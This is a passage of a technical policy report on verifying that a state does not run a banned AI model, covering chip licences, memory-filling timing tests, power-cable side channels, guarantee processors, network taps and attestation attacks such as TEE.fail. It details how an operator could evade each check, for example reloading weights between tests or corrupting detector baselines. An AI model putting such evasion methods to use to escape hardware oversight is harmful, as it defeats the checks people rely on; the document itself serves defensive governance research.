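Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job uses. Suppose each accelerator can perform at most 2,000 trillion operations a second, and the operator declares that one server spent the month translating text with a permitted model of 50 billion active weights. The server wrote 13 billion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations. At a utilization of 3.1 percent, that work would take all of the server's 5,760 chip-hours. But if a better-written program could have reached 5 percent, the same work would have taken only 3,600. The other 2,160 chip-hours equal a month's use of three accelerators, which can hold a compressed copy of the named model.

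The verifier would struggle to say which utilization rate is right. Baker and colleagues cite rates from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest estimating the best achievable rate from similar jobs elsewhere or from a theoretical model of the chip, but expect significant uncertainty to remain. An operator can hide work if the verifier assumes too low a rate, but too high a rate will lead the verifier to accuse honest operators whose programs are merely inefficient.

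The weather can cause larger differences than those the verifier is looking for. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. In the example, 1 to 2 percent of the hall is 100 to 200 accelerators, or 12 to 25 servers. To keep the uncertainty below one server, the verifier would have to predict each job's running time to within 0.08 percent, which looks unrealistic.

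#### Counting operations instead of hours

A trustworthy meter for operations would remove much of this uncertainty, because the verifier could compare the number of operations a job needed with the number recorded, without judging how fast the job should have run. If the translation needed 1.3 × 10²¹ operations and the meters recorded 1.6 × 10²¹, the server must have done other work as well.

The operator would then have to exaggerate the declared work itself. It could declare a program full of unnecessary instructions, run a version without them, and use the spare capacity for the named model. Baker and colleagues propose limiting how many operations a chip may perform for each operation the declared model needs. The limit would have to be looser for training, where programs often recalculate intermediate results because that is quicker than fetching them from memory. Serving rarely requires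 this, so the verifier could set its limit close to one.

An operator could also declare more tokens than it generated. To check this, the verifier could ask to see a sample of the text, rerun part of the job on its own machines, or compare the chip's readings with those of meters outside the chip.

This kind of accounting is therefore much better at ruling out a mass service than a single copy. A 5 percent error is too small to hide the 500 servers of a large public service, but it could easily hide the one server a government hacking team needs.

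### How a run licence works

A run licence, which O'Gara and colleagues call an offline licence, is a digital permission for a chip to do a certain amount of work. That amount might be measured in operations, memory traffic or time. When the chip has used up its licence, it stops or slows down until its owner supplies a new one.

The operator has several obvious ways to cheat, and the licence needs a defense against each one:

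- To prevent forgery, the licence carries the issuer's digital signature, and the chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can change.
- To prevent reuse, each licence has a number, and the chip rejects any number that is not higher than the last.
- To prevent copying, the licence names one particular chip, and no other chip accepts it.
- To prevent stockpiling, the licence has an expiry date, and the chip has a clock that the operator cannot set.

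All of this depends on a secure meter, because an operator who can reset the count of work done can keep using a one-day licence indefinitely.

Chip companies already sell something similar. Intel On Demand, cited by O'Gara and colleagues, requires customers to buy a licence before they can use certain features of a processor. Intel can sue customers who cheat, but no court can force a state to keep an agreement it has decided to break.

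The length of a licence determines how long an operator can cheat once it decides to break the agreement. In one of Petrie and colleagues' examples, the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator unless its firmware is updated every three months. An operator that broke the agreement the day after an update could serve the named model at full speed for almost three months. Daily licences would cut this to a day, but the hall would need 10,000 new licences a day, and a failure in the licensing system could stop all work there, including hospitals' work.

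Ansari describes a RAND design in which an accelerator falls back to 1 percent of its normal performance once its licence expires. If that slowed all parts of the chip equally, a server with the named model would generate 50 tokens a second instead of 5,000. Each of 200 conversations would get one token every four seconds, which is too slow for chatting but acceptable for a program that runs overnight. If the operator loaded the model on every server, the unlicensed hall could still generate 5.4 billion tokens a day. A licence meant to stop the named model would need to stop the chip completely or reduce its speed to far below 1 percent of normal.

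#### Allowances inside the chip

If a chip has only one licence check, an attacker has only that check to defeat. Petrie has therefore proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator, each controlling circuitry that the chip cannot work without. Ansari describes the design in some detail.

Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip runs. To get more, the block generates a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old licence, and checks the new licence's signature against a public key built into the circuit. If the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off the circuitry it controls, and the accelerator makes errors and becomes useless. An attacker who disabled one block would still have to disable all the others.

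The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 per block is too few, because protecting each block against attacks on its power supply, or against attackers who infer secrets from its electricity use, would take more circuitry. Even if each block needed four times as many transistors, the total would be 2 percent of the number in an H100.

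#### Disabling a chip for good

In Petrie and colleagues' design, sensors detect an attempt to open the sealed enclosure, and the system erases the secret keys inside. If the owner chose this or an agreement required it, the system could also blow many microscopic fuses on the accelerator, permanently disabling the chip. The design keeps this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

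Permanently disabling a chip makes sense as a response to tampering, because a chip with broken protections could otherwise run anything. It is a poor response to a missed deadline or an unexplained gap in the records, because a fuse blown by mistake leaves the operator without an accelerator, whereas a licence that expires by mistake only interrupts its work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms would cause trouble in clusters of thousands of chips.

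### Connecting the licence to the model

An ordinary run licence limits when a chip works and how much computing it does, but not which model it runs. If the operator of the example hall holds valid licences for all 10,000 accelerators, it can use the chips for translation, climate simulation or the named model, and their allowances would go down in the same way in each case.

A smaller allowance would at least reduce the number of hours the verifier has to examine. If the operator's declared work needs only 70 percent of the hall's capacity, the agreement could license 5.04 million chip-hours instead of 7.2 million. The chips would be unable to work for the other 2.16 million, so the verifier would not have to check whether they were idle then. It would still have to check the 5.04 million chip-hours when they worked.

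To make the licence depend on which model the chips run, the agreement has to tie it to the signed workload records. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow themselves down unless the verifier periodically confirms from those records that the chips are complying. In the hall, the operator would hand over January's records, and the accelerators would receive their February licences only after the verifier had checked the records.

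Enforcement under this arrangement is delayed, since an operator that served the named model on 2 January would keep its licence until the end of the month. Licences also don't make the records more accurate, so a false record that fools the verifier will earn a valid licence. But they give the operator less to gain by withholding records, because its accelerators stop if the verifier isn't satisfied. Without licences, the operator could refuse to explain a gap and continue working while the two states argue.

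Licences could also help with chips that the verifier doesn't know about, because an accelerator in a secret building would soon become useless without them. This works only if every advanced chip requires licences, so the two states would still have to find older chips and monitor the factories that make new ones.

A stricter design would have the hardware check the rules itself and refuse to run the named model. Disguised weights and altered copies would make this check harder, just as they make records harder to verify, and nobody would be present to investigate doubtful cases. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues think fully automatic checking on the chip is probably infeasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

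### The off-switch objection

If a state needs its rival's permission to run its own chips, the rival can turn them off remotely. The rival could withhold licences during a trade dispute or just before a war, which would stop computing at hospitals and research laboratories as well as the named model. Ansari considers this political problem, rather than any technical one, the main objection to disabling chips remotely.

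American proposals give other countries reason to worry. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned to introduce a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips sold abroad and for preventing them from starting up without a proper licence under US export controls. Such a law would give the United States control over licences for other countries' chips, but nobody would have that control over chips in the United States.

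The usual reply is to require several governments to approve each licence. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set the rules that the hardware enforces. Ansari describes their proposal to require licences to have approval from all or a majority of a defined set of governments.

If five governments issue licences and all five have to sign, any one of them can shut down the hall by refusing. If a majority of three is enough, it takes three refusals, so the rival could not stop the chips alone and the operator could not license itself alone. With only two states, either both have to sign and each can shut down the other's chips, or one signature is enough and each can license its own. To avoid both problems, the two rivals would have to bring in other governments that neither controls.

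Finding those governments may be harder than building the technology, which does not exist yet either. Ansari found no prototype of a system requiring approval by several parties and rates the idea speculative. Its designers would have to decide what happens when a government doesn't respond, who chooses the members, and who holds the signing keys.

Baker and colleagues propose a way to avoid the off-switch. The operator would issue its own licences, using only a few of its chips, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The verifier could see every licence request but could not refuse any. If the operator had declared 10,000 accelerators and 10,800 requested licences, the verifier would know that 800 were undeclared. The operator would need backup licensing chips in secure places, because a rival that sabotaged the originals could shut down the whole hall.

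This version can't force anyone to comply, but the two states in the example mainly want evidence, and either can already respond to cheating by ending its own restraint. They would probably accept this version much more readily than a licence that the other side could withhold.

### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari's survey rates mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. On-chip operation meters, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences are all rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The ratings come from Ansari's own reading of published work, not from a panel of engineers, and may miss unpublished progress by companies or intelligence agencies.

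Ansari takes the timetable from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, which estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun when Ansari's survey appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari also warns that the few companies and countries that now dominate advanced chipmaking may lose that position between about 2032 and 2036, after which it would be harder to make every manufacturer include the mechanisms.

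Implementing licences in firmware could shorten the wait, and Petrie published a design for a minimal system of this kind in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues consider mechanisms that can be added to existing chips especially valuable, because manufacturers keep producing unprotected accelerators. However, a firmware licence would depend on secure boot, and an operator that bypassed secure boot could remove the licence.

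Replacing the hall's accelerators with new ones would not solve the problem by itself. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator stays in service for about three years, so the operator would probably replace all 10,000 within a few years anyway. But old accelerators without a meter or a licence can still run the named model after they leave the hall, and six are enough for a full copy. The agreement would have to require the operator to destroy the old accelerators while inspectors watched.

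## Checks that do not rely on the chip's own word

Signed reports, workload records, meters and licences are useless if the operator has extracted a chip's private key or taken over its firmware, because the operator can then forge whatever the verifier asks for. The verifier therefore needs tests that still work on a chip it doesn't trust. These rely on physical limits, such as how much data fits in the chip's memory, or on equipment the verifier owns, such as a sensor on a power cable.

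### Leaving no room for the weights

The named model has to be in accelerator memory to run at a useful speed, so the verifier could fill that memory by sending the accelerator 192 GB of random numbers. Later, without warning, it would send a nonce and require a hash of the nonce and the random numbers together before a deadline. No program can compress random numbers, so an accelerator that still holds all of them has no room for the model's weights.

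The idea comes from proofs of secure erasure, which cryptographers designed for small devices such as sensors. To check that a sensor no longer contains a virus, its owner sends enough random data to fill the sensor's whole memory, then asks for the data back. If the sensor returns all of it, the virus must be gone, because the data left no room for it.

An accelerator does have somewhere else to keep things. The operator could move the random numbers into the memory of the server's CPU, load the named model in their place, and fetch the numbers back when the verifier asks for the hash. The deadline is there to catch this. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give typical speeds for an H100: about 3 TB a second to its own memory and 128 GB a second to the rest of the server, which is 64 GB a second in each direction. At those speeds, an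 accelerator can read 192 GB from its own memory in about 0.06 seconds, but needs 3 seconds to fetch the same amount from the CPU's memory. The delay depends on how much the operator has moved:

extra time ≈ data moved out ÷ speed of the link

| What the operator keeps in the accelerators | Random data moved out of each | Extra time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the named model on six accelerators | 167 GB | 2.6 seconds |
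| One copy spread over all eight | 125 GB | 2.0 seconds |
| One compressed copy spread over all eight | 62.5 GB | 1.0 second |
| One copy spread over ten servers | 12.5 GB | 0.2 seconds |

A hash of all the data forces the accelerator to fetch everything that is missing. Asking for a few random pieces instead would be less work for the accelerator, but a one-megabyte piece takes only about 16 microseconds to cross the link, and a verifier would struggle to notice so short a delay.

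The verifier also has to test all eight accelerators in a server at once, with different data for each. Otherwise one accelerator could store its neighbor's random numbers and send them over the fast links between accelerators, which Petrie and Aarne put at 900 GB a second. For the same reason, the verifier would have to disconnect servers that share a fast network or test them all at once.

Filling the memory of every accelerator in the hall takes 1,920 TB of random numbers. Sending them from abroad over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take almost two days, so the verifier would want its own small computer in the hall to generate them. That computer could produce them from a short secret seed and keep only the seed. The operator must never learn the seed, because an accelerator that had it could regenerate the numbers on demand instead of storing them.

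### Timing tests on real accelerators

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) built a memory test of this kind and three tests based on arithmetic puzzles. They wanted signals that a verifier could use without trusting the server or the accelerator. They ran the tests on an H100 and on a T4, an older and much smaller Nvidia accelerator.

| Test | What the accelerator has to do | Hardware | Result |
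|---|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | T4 | Answers took longer while a language model was running, and longer still with a bigger model |
| Sequential puzzle | Square a huge number repeatedly, where each step needs the result of the last | T4 | Times varied much less than in the search puzzle, and language models again caused delays |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | H100 | Bigger models caused longer delays |
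| Memory test | Hash 60 GB of stored random data, reading it in an unpredictable order | H100 | Answers came more than 350 milliseconds late when the data was in the server's memory |

The puzzles detect competition for the chip's arithmetic circuits. If a chip that should be idle takes too long to multiply two matrices, another program is probably using it. Different puzzles use different circuits, and the matrix puzzle uses the ones that perform most of a language model's computation.

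The accelerator would have to work on puzzles all the time, though, to leave no capacity for the named model. Monfared and colleagues found that continuous puzzles used considerable extra power and slowed legitimate models on the same chip. Petrie and Aarne say a modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. At that rate, running puzzles on all 10,000 accelerators in the example hall would use 12 megawatts.

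The memory test needs far less energy because the accelerator only works when a question arrives, but it takes up memory. In one trial, Monfared and colleagues ran language models of different sizes beside the 60 GB of random data. The largest, with 72 billion weights, didn't fit in the remaining memory and pushed some of the random data out, so the answer came late. The smaller models caused less delay. A memory test can therefore rule out only models too big for the space it leaves free.

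The results are encouraging but preliminary. In 550 measurements, the answers made it easy to tell whether the data was inside or outside the accelerator's memory. But Monfared and colleagues placed the data themselves and did not test against an operator trying to shorten the delay. They set no formal threshold for a late answer and give no rates for false alarms or missed violations. They describe the tests as sources of statistical evidence and do not claim to prove what a chip has run.

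Another accelerator could also run the test in place of the one being checked. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding errors, which differ between types of accelerator, to check which type of hardware ran a computation. These errors don't distinguish two accelerators of the same type, so a spare H100 in another room could run the test in place of one that was serving the named model. An inspector would still need to plug directly into the server or find some other way to tie the result to one chip.

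### How long a passed test counts

A server can hold the named model's weights in CPU memory during a test and load them back onto the accelerators afterward. Over eight links with a combined speed of 512 GB a second, a terabyte of weights would take about two seconds to reload. Passing one test therefore shows only that the model wasn't in the accelerators' memory at that moment.

Repeated tests work well for chips meant to stay idle, because those chips can keep the random data indefinitely. Monfared and colleagues waited a random time of up to two minutes between tests, or one minute on average. At that rate, a server idle for 116 hours, like the one in the January example, would face about 7,000 tests. An operator who loaded the named model and left it there would fail the next test.

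Short bursts of use are also risky for the operator. Suppose that immediately after a test, the operator spends two seconds loading the model, five seconds serving it and three seconds restoring the random data. The next test has an 8 percent chance of arriving during those ten seconds. After 20 attempts, the operator would have served the model for 100 seconds and would have an 82 percent chance of having failed a test.

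A working server can't give up all its memory. The verifier could fill only the part that the permitted work doesn't need, but the operator might then remove the permitted model to make space for the named one. To prevent this, the random data would have to fill more than 1,036 GB of each server's 1,536 GB, leaving less than 500 GB, which is too little for even a compressed copy of the named model. A translation service with a 200 GB model could run in the remaining memory, but most operators would not want to lose two-thirds of their most expensive memory. An operator could still get around this limit by splitting a copy between two servers.

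Memory tests are therefore most useful for accelerators that the operator doesn't need. If the declared work takes 7,000 of the hall's 10,000 accelerators, the verifier could keep the other 3,000 full of random data and use other methods to check the 7,000 in use.

### Reading the power cable

The current an accelerator draws rises and falls as it works, and a sensor outside the chip can record the pattern. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a chip similar to the H100. The coil detects the changing magnetic field around the cable, so nobody has to cut the cable or install anything on the server. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and trained a program to sort them into training, serving and non-AI work. The program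 was right 97 percent of the time, even with language models that were absent from its training data.

Training is easy to recognize because, unlike serving, it updates the model's weights. After processing a batch of examples, the accelerator calculates corrections to the weights and applies them. Applying them mostly means moving data to and from memory, so the chip briefly draws less current.

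*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a similar experiment on a wider range of hardware, but with readings that the chips supply, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. As with usage meters, the operator's software could falsify these readings, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method needs hardware that protects and signs the readings.

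In both experiments, the researchers' programs learned from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used only examples of permitted work. His program learned what the current looks like when an H200 is generating text, reading requests or idle, and it flagged anything else. He used a similar coil to record 23.4 hours of current, including periods when he tried to hide training among the permitted work.

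| Study | Readings | Accuracy on the whole range of work | Detection of training in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Coil on one H200 | 97 percent, ordinary work only | At least 99 percent for three of four new disguises; 48 to 88 percent for the other, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own, on nine types of GPU | 98.2 percent | 95.2 percent on average for new disguises; 43 to 87 percent for the hardest, designed with knowledge of the detector |
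| Kimpson | Coil on one H200 | Not measured in this way | At least 99.9 percent of five-second windows; all 188 hidden episodes |

The 188 episodes in Kimpson's test lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and half of the new alarms started within 3 seconds. His program had not been given any examples of disguises, so the result doesn't depend on the verifier guessing how an operator will cheat. But he did not test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it. Rahman and Tajdari did, and their detection rates fell furthest against that kind of operator. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed the operator's own training by 28 to 69 percent.

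#### False alarms and bad recordings

Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate for every accelerator in the example hall, inspectors would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour. His recordings are also too short to give a reliable rate. They include less than half an hour of text generation on the day of the final test, and although that produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as six an hour.

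The detector also depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. If the verifier accidentally leaves out one kind, the mistake is usually obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, for example, the alarm was on 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

Corrupted recordings are much more dangerous. Kimpson set the detector's sensitivity with 340 five-second windows of permitted work. When he added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training, the detector no longer caught any hidden training of one kind. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would have no reason to suspect a problem.

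The operator controls the chip during these recordings, so inspectors would have to make sure it runs only the permitted work. Kimpson recommends recording on several days, because after a short recording from a single day, the detector flagged 29 percent of normal text generation on other days. He also recommends regularly testing the detector with work it should flag. The test work has to resemble the permitted work closely, because in the corrupted case the detector still caught ordinary training more than 99 percent of the time while missing hidden training.

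All of Kimpson's AI work used one small model with 168 million weights on one accelerator. Nobody has shown that the method works for a trillion-weight model running across eight accelerators, or for a data hall where hundreds of customers change their programs every week. The permitted recordings would have to cover all those programs.

A sensor can also help limit the amount of hidden work without identifying it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how far power readings alone can do this. They found, according to Kimpson's summary, that the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work and see how much power it needs. For the six missing hours in the January example, a simple power meter could replace a usage meter on the chip. The coils in these experiments couldn't, because they respond only to changes in the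 current, not to the total.

### Telling one served model from another

These detectors test for training, but the operator in the example has promised not to serve the named model and may serve others. Weights stay fixed while either the named model or a permitted one is being served, so the best clue to training, changing weights, is missing in both cases. Finding no training in the hall therefore does not show which models the operator is serving.

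Training detectors could still support part of the agreement. The operator has to do some training to distill the named model into a smaller one, or to fine-tune it until it no longer resembles the original. A sensor that detects undeclared training would make this harder to do in the hall, though not elsewhere.

There is some evidence that a sensor can tell served models apart. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded power and temperature on an Nvidia A40 while it ran publicly available models. They took about seven readings a second for two minutes at a time and trained a program to identify each model's family. It identified the family correctly 95 percent of the time for eight language models and 91.25 percent for eight image models. Models with more layers generally drew more power and heated the chip faster.

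This is closer to what the verifier needs, but the models were small, with at most a few billion weights, and nobody was trying to disguise them. The researchers also let the chip cool to 28°C before each recording. In a busy data center, the pattern would depend on how many people were using the model, how long their questions were and what had run before. The readings also came from the chip's own sensors, so an operator could falsify them. When the researchers reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that customers with more sensitive work should turn such readings off, which would protect those customers' secrets but also remove the verifier's evidence.

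More detailed readings have not produced much better results. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used the accelerator's performance counters to oversee models without looking at their contents. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the system identified families of served models with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but made the work take 13 to 54 times as long. A server that normally produces 5,000 tokens a second would produce between about 90 and 390. The verifier could use the method for occasional checks if it could trust the counters.

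Kimpson's approach might work better because it doesn't require a recording of the named model. If the verifier has recorded every permitted model on a server, the named model should appear unfamiliar. One of his results gives some support for this. When he left request reading out of the permitted recordings, the detector flagged all of it, even though the same model was running. But reading requests and writing responses load the chip very differently, while two models of similar size may not. He did not test whether the detector would flag a different model doing the same task.

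Sensors that could identify a particular model might also reveal its weights. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured electromagnetic emissions at close range to extract weights from the part of a GPU that does most AI arithmetic. They also found that a GPU running language models leaks signals that an antenna can pick up through glass from a meter away. Their work on language models is exploratory, and they don't claim to have copied a large one. Still, a state would be reluctant to let its rival attach fast sensors to 10,000 accelerators.

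A slower sensor could reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal changes fewer than 20,000 times a second, and their program worked almost as well with only one in every 256 measurements. The two states could agree on a sensor that physically can't record faster changes. Even that sensor would reveal something, since Chaudhuri and colleagues learned about the number of layers in a model from seven readings a second.

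### A guarantee processor on the data path

Sensors measure only side effects of the work, but a guarantee processor sealed in with the accelerator could read the data itself. Petrie and Aarne's report describes how to engineer such a chip and compares several places to put it. They favor a position they call an interlock, where every instruction and piece of data must pass through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer it can read, on its way into the accelerator. The verifier then doesn't have to trust anything the accelerator reports about itself, as long as nobody opens the sealed enclosure around the two chips.

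The closer the guarantee processor sits to the accelerator's memory, the more it can see, and the more data it has to handle. These are Petrie and Aarne's approximate figures for current hardware:

| Position | Data passing by | What the guarantee processor could see of the named model |
|---|---|---|
| Between the accelerator and its memory | 3,000 GB a second | Every reading of the weights |
| On the links between accelerators | 900 GB a second | Intermediate results passing from one shard to the next |
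| On the connection to the rest of the server | 128 GB a second | The weights as they load, then instructions and text |
| In the network card | 100 GB a second | Text going in and out, and the weights if they arrive over the network |
| On the server's management board | Very little | Power use and similar readings |

The network card is the easiest place to start because it is a separate part that data centers can already swap. Amazon makes its own cards for its latest Nvidia servers. Petrie and Aarne consider a modified card a promising way to add guarantee processors to existing accelerators. Such a card would be well placed to check a large training run, because thousands of accelerators have to exchange data over the network.

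The named model is harder to detect there because it fits inside one server. If the server loads the weights from its own disks, they never pass through the network card. Only text does, about 20 KB a second in the example, and it looks like the text from any other model.

A guarantee processor in the network card could read the accelerator's memory directly, which Nvidia's hardware already supports, then hash a few randomly chosen regions and compare them with the declared weights. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might falsify the readings, because they pass through other components on the way. Nvidia's Confidential Computing also currently blocks such access by outside devices, so the verifier would need either a change to that feature or a guarantee processor nearer to the memory.

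Guarantee processors could also show which accelerators are working together. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data, and each guarantee processor encrypts its accelerator's outgoing data and gives the key only to the declared partners. An outside authority could approve every such group and keep a list. This would help against an operator that splits the named model between two servers, because the accelerators in one couldn't read data from the other without a key. But one compromised guarantee processor could read everything its partners send it and forge messages from them.

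Encryption takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work as a share of what an H100 can do:

share = data per second × operations per byte ÷ the chip's operations per second

At 75 operations per byte, encrypting all traffic between accelerators would take about 3 percent of a chip's computing capacity (900 billion bytes per second × 75 ÷ 1,980 trillion operations per second). Encrypting all memory traffic would take about 11 percent, and encrypting the connection to the rest of the server about 0.5 percent. Dedicated circuits could do this more efficiently.

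The guarantee processor might also need to check the accelerator's arithmetic. A Blackwell accelerator has 192 identical processing units, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor should be fast enough to repeat the work of one of them. It would need about 0.5 percent as much computing power as the accelerator, and could check a different unit each time. If an operator claimed to be running a permitted model while the accelerator ran the named one, the repeated calculations wouldn't match the accelerator's results.

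If the agreement defines the named model by what it can do, the guarantee processor could also oversee a private capability test and confirm that the test ran on the right model, as Petrie and colleagues describe. Researchers have tried such tests with existing confidential computing, but not with a guarantee processor.

Most of the other checks have only been proposed. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that measures power at high resolution, which is closer to Gargiulo and Kulp's coil than to an interlock. Petrie and Aarne estimate that guarantee processors built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected chips at the frontier of AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding guarantee processors to existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker could more easily separate the processor from the accelerator.

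### Tapping the network

The verifier could also put its own equipment on the cables around the accelerators. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data that passes along a cable. It works the same way whatever chips are at either end. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a design that adds verification equipment to existing data centers and could in principle use only off-the-shelf parts. Under this design, confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

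Traffic through taps at the edge of the hall is small enough to store in full. If all 1,250 servers send out 20 KB of text a second, the total is 25 MB a second, or about 65 TB a month, which fits on a few disks. Traffic inside the hall is too large to store. With one network card for each accelerator, each able to carry 100 GB a second, the internal network could carry up to a million gigabytes a second. A tap could instead keep one 32-byte hash for each second of traffic on each cable. For 10,000 cables, a month of hashes would take up about 830 GB.

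The hashes commit the operator to one record of the data. The verifier can later choose a random second and ask for the data that passed along a cable during that second. If the operator provides different data, the hash won't match. The system in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does this at the edge of a data center.

Taps can provide evidence about which model was running, which the current sensors so far cannot. Suppose the named model answered a user's question. The answer crossed the tap, so the operator has to include it in its records and name the model that wrote it. If the operator names the permitted translation model instead, the verifier can have a trusted computer in the hall run that model on the same question. A different answer would show that the record is false.

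The verifier can't require an exact match, because different types of accelerator round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change a word. Exact matching would also require the operator to record the random choices made in generating the answer. The verifier could instead check whether the permitted model would be likely to produce that answer. A close relative of the permitted model, such as a lightly fine-tuned copy, might pass this check, but a model with very different skills probably would not.

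The less the operator hides, the more answers the verifier has to check. If one server in 1,250 runs the named model and produces as much text as each of the others, its answers make up 0.08 percent of the total. The verifier would have to check about 3,700 random answers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one from that server. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, one server could regenerate all 3,700 in a little over 12 minutes.

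This works only if the tap captures the real answer. An operator could hide the named model's answers inside other data, just as it could hide weights, and the verifier would then rerun a job that looked normal. Limiting how much each service can send would leave less room for this. Staff could also use the model at a terminal inside the building and carry the results out on a drive, bypassing the taps. The system overview treats physical security, including control over who enters, as a condition for the whole design.

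## Tampering when the chips belong to a state

In the example hall, the guards, technicians and managers all work for the state whose promise the verifier is checking. That state can open a server and alter it without breaking in, and nobody in the building has a reason to raise the alarm.

### An attacker that owns the hall

Ansari sorts potential attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and software. Well-funded groups outside government could also buy equipment for some physical attacks. States have access to laboratories that normally investigate why chips fail but can also open a chip, study its circuits and alter them.

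A state also has plenty of time, because the operator's engineers can work on one server for months. They can practice on accelerators of the same model that aren't on the agreement's list. Every chip has its own private key, so destroying one of these would not reveal a registered accelerator's key, but it could teach the engineers how to extract it. At $30,000 per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, ruining 50 would cost $1.5 million. If the engineers then broke a registered accelerator by mistake, the operator could report an ordinary failure.

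A state can also keep tampering secret more easily. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that tampering with a server in a big cloud company's data center takes a chain of people, any of whom might leave traces or talk. A state can order its staff to help and punish them for talking. The post notes that even in the United States, the government can send a cloud company a national security letter, which demands records and forbids the company from telling its customers about the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

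Ansari doubts that even a state could afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time. That gives some protection against a state secretly running the named model for large numbers of users, but very little against it running a single copy, which needs only one server. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture would affect every chip at once, and Ansari considers such a flaw the more serious threat from states.

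### Attacks that vendors exclude

Chip companies publish threat models, which describe the attacks their security features should withstand. These threat models leave out most of what a state could do. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's features don't protect the accelerator's own operation from physical attack, because NVIDIA designed them to isolate cloud customers from each other. Intel and AMD, whose CPUs run the confidential virtual machines, also exclude attacks that involve tampering with the server's hardware. They expect the data center's operator to provide physical security, but under a treaty the operator is the party that might tamper with the hardware.

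Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access, since customers use them to avoid trusting the cloud company. He is right that many customers understand the product this way. But the vendors' position matters to a verifier because it means they might not fix a flaw that requires physical access to exploit.

#### TEE.fail and related attacks

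In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that an attacker with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could obtain attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and let GPU work pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. Earlier research had put the price of the equipment at about $170,000. Companies that relied on these security features had often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

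The accelerator's key stayed secret. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service checks the accelerator's report together with measurements from the CPU. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's measurements, they could pass off a genuine accelerator report from a different computer as one from their own.

Researchers have disclosed several related attacks. WireTap (September 2025) let an attacker with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment forge attestation reports from older Intel servers. Fabricked (April 2026) let a dishonest host forge AMD's attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. It required control of the server's software but no physical access or special hardware. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester,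 Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation on Intel's current system using control of the server's software, one brief visit and $159 in parts.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state that used such an attack would keep it secret.

#### What the vendors have repaired

Intel acknowledged in an announcement, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that the attack affected its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 line, but said that such attacks remained out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for the same reason. It had also declined to fix an earlier attack that required access to the motherboard, which it described in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

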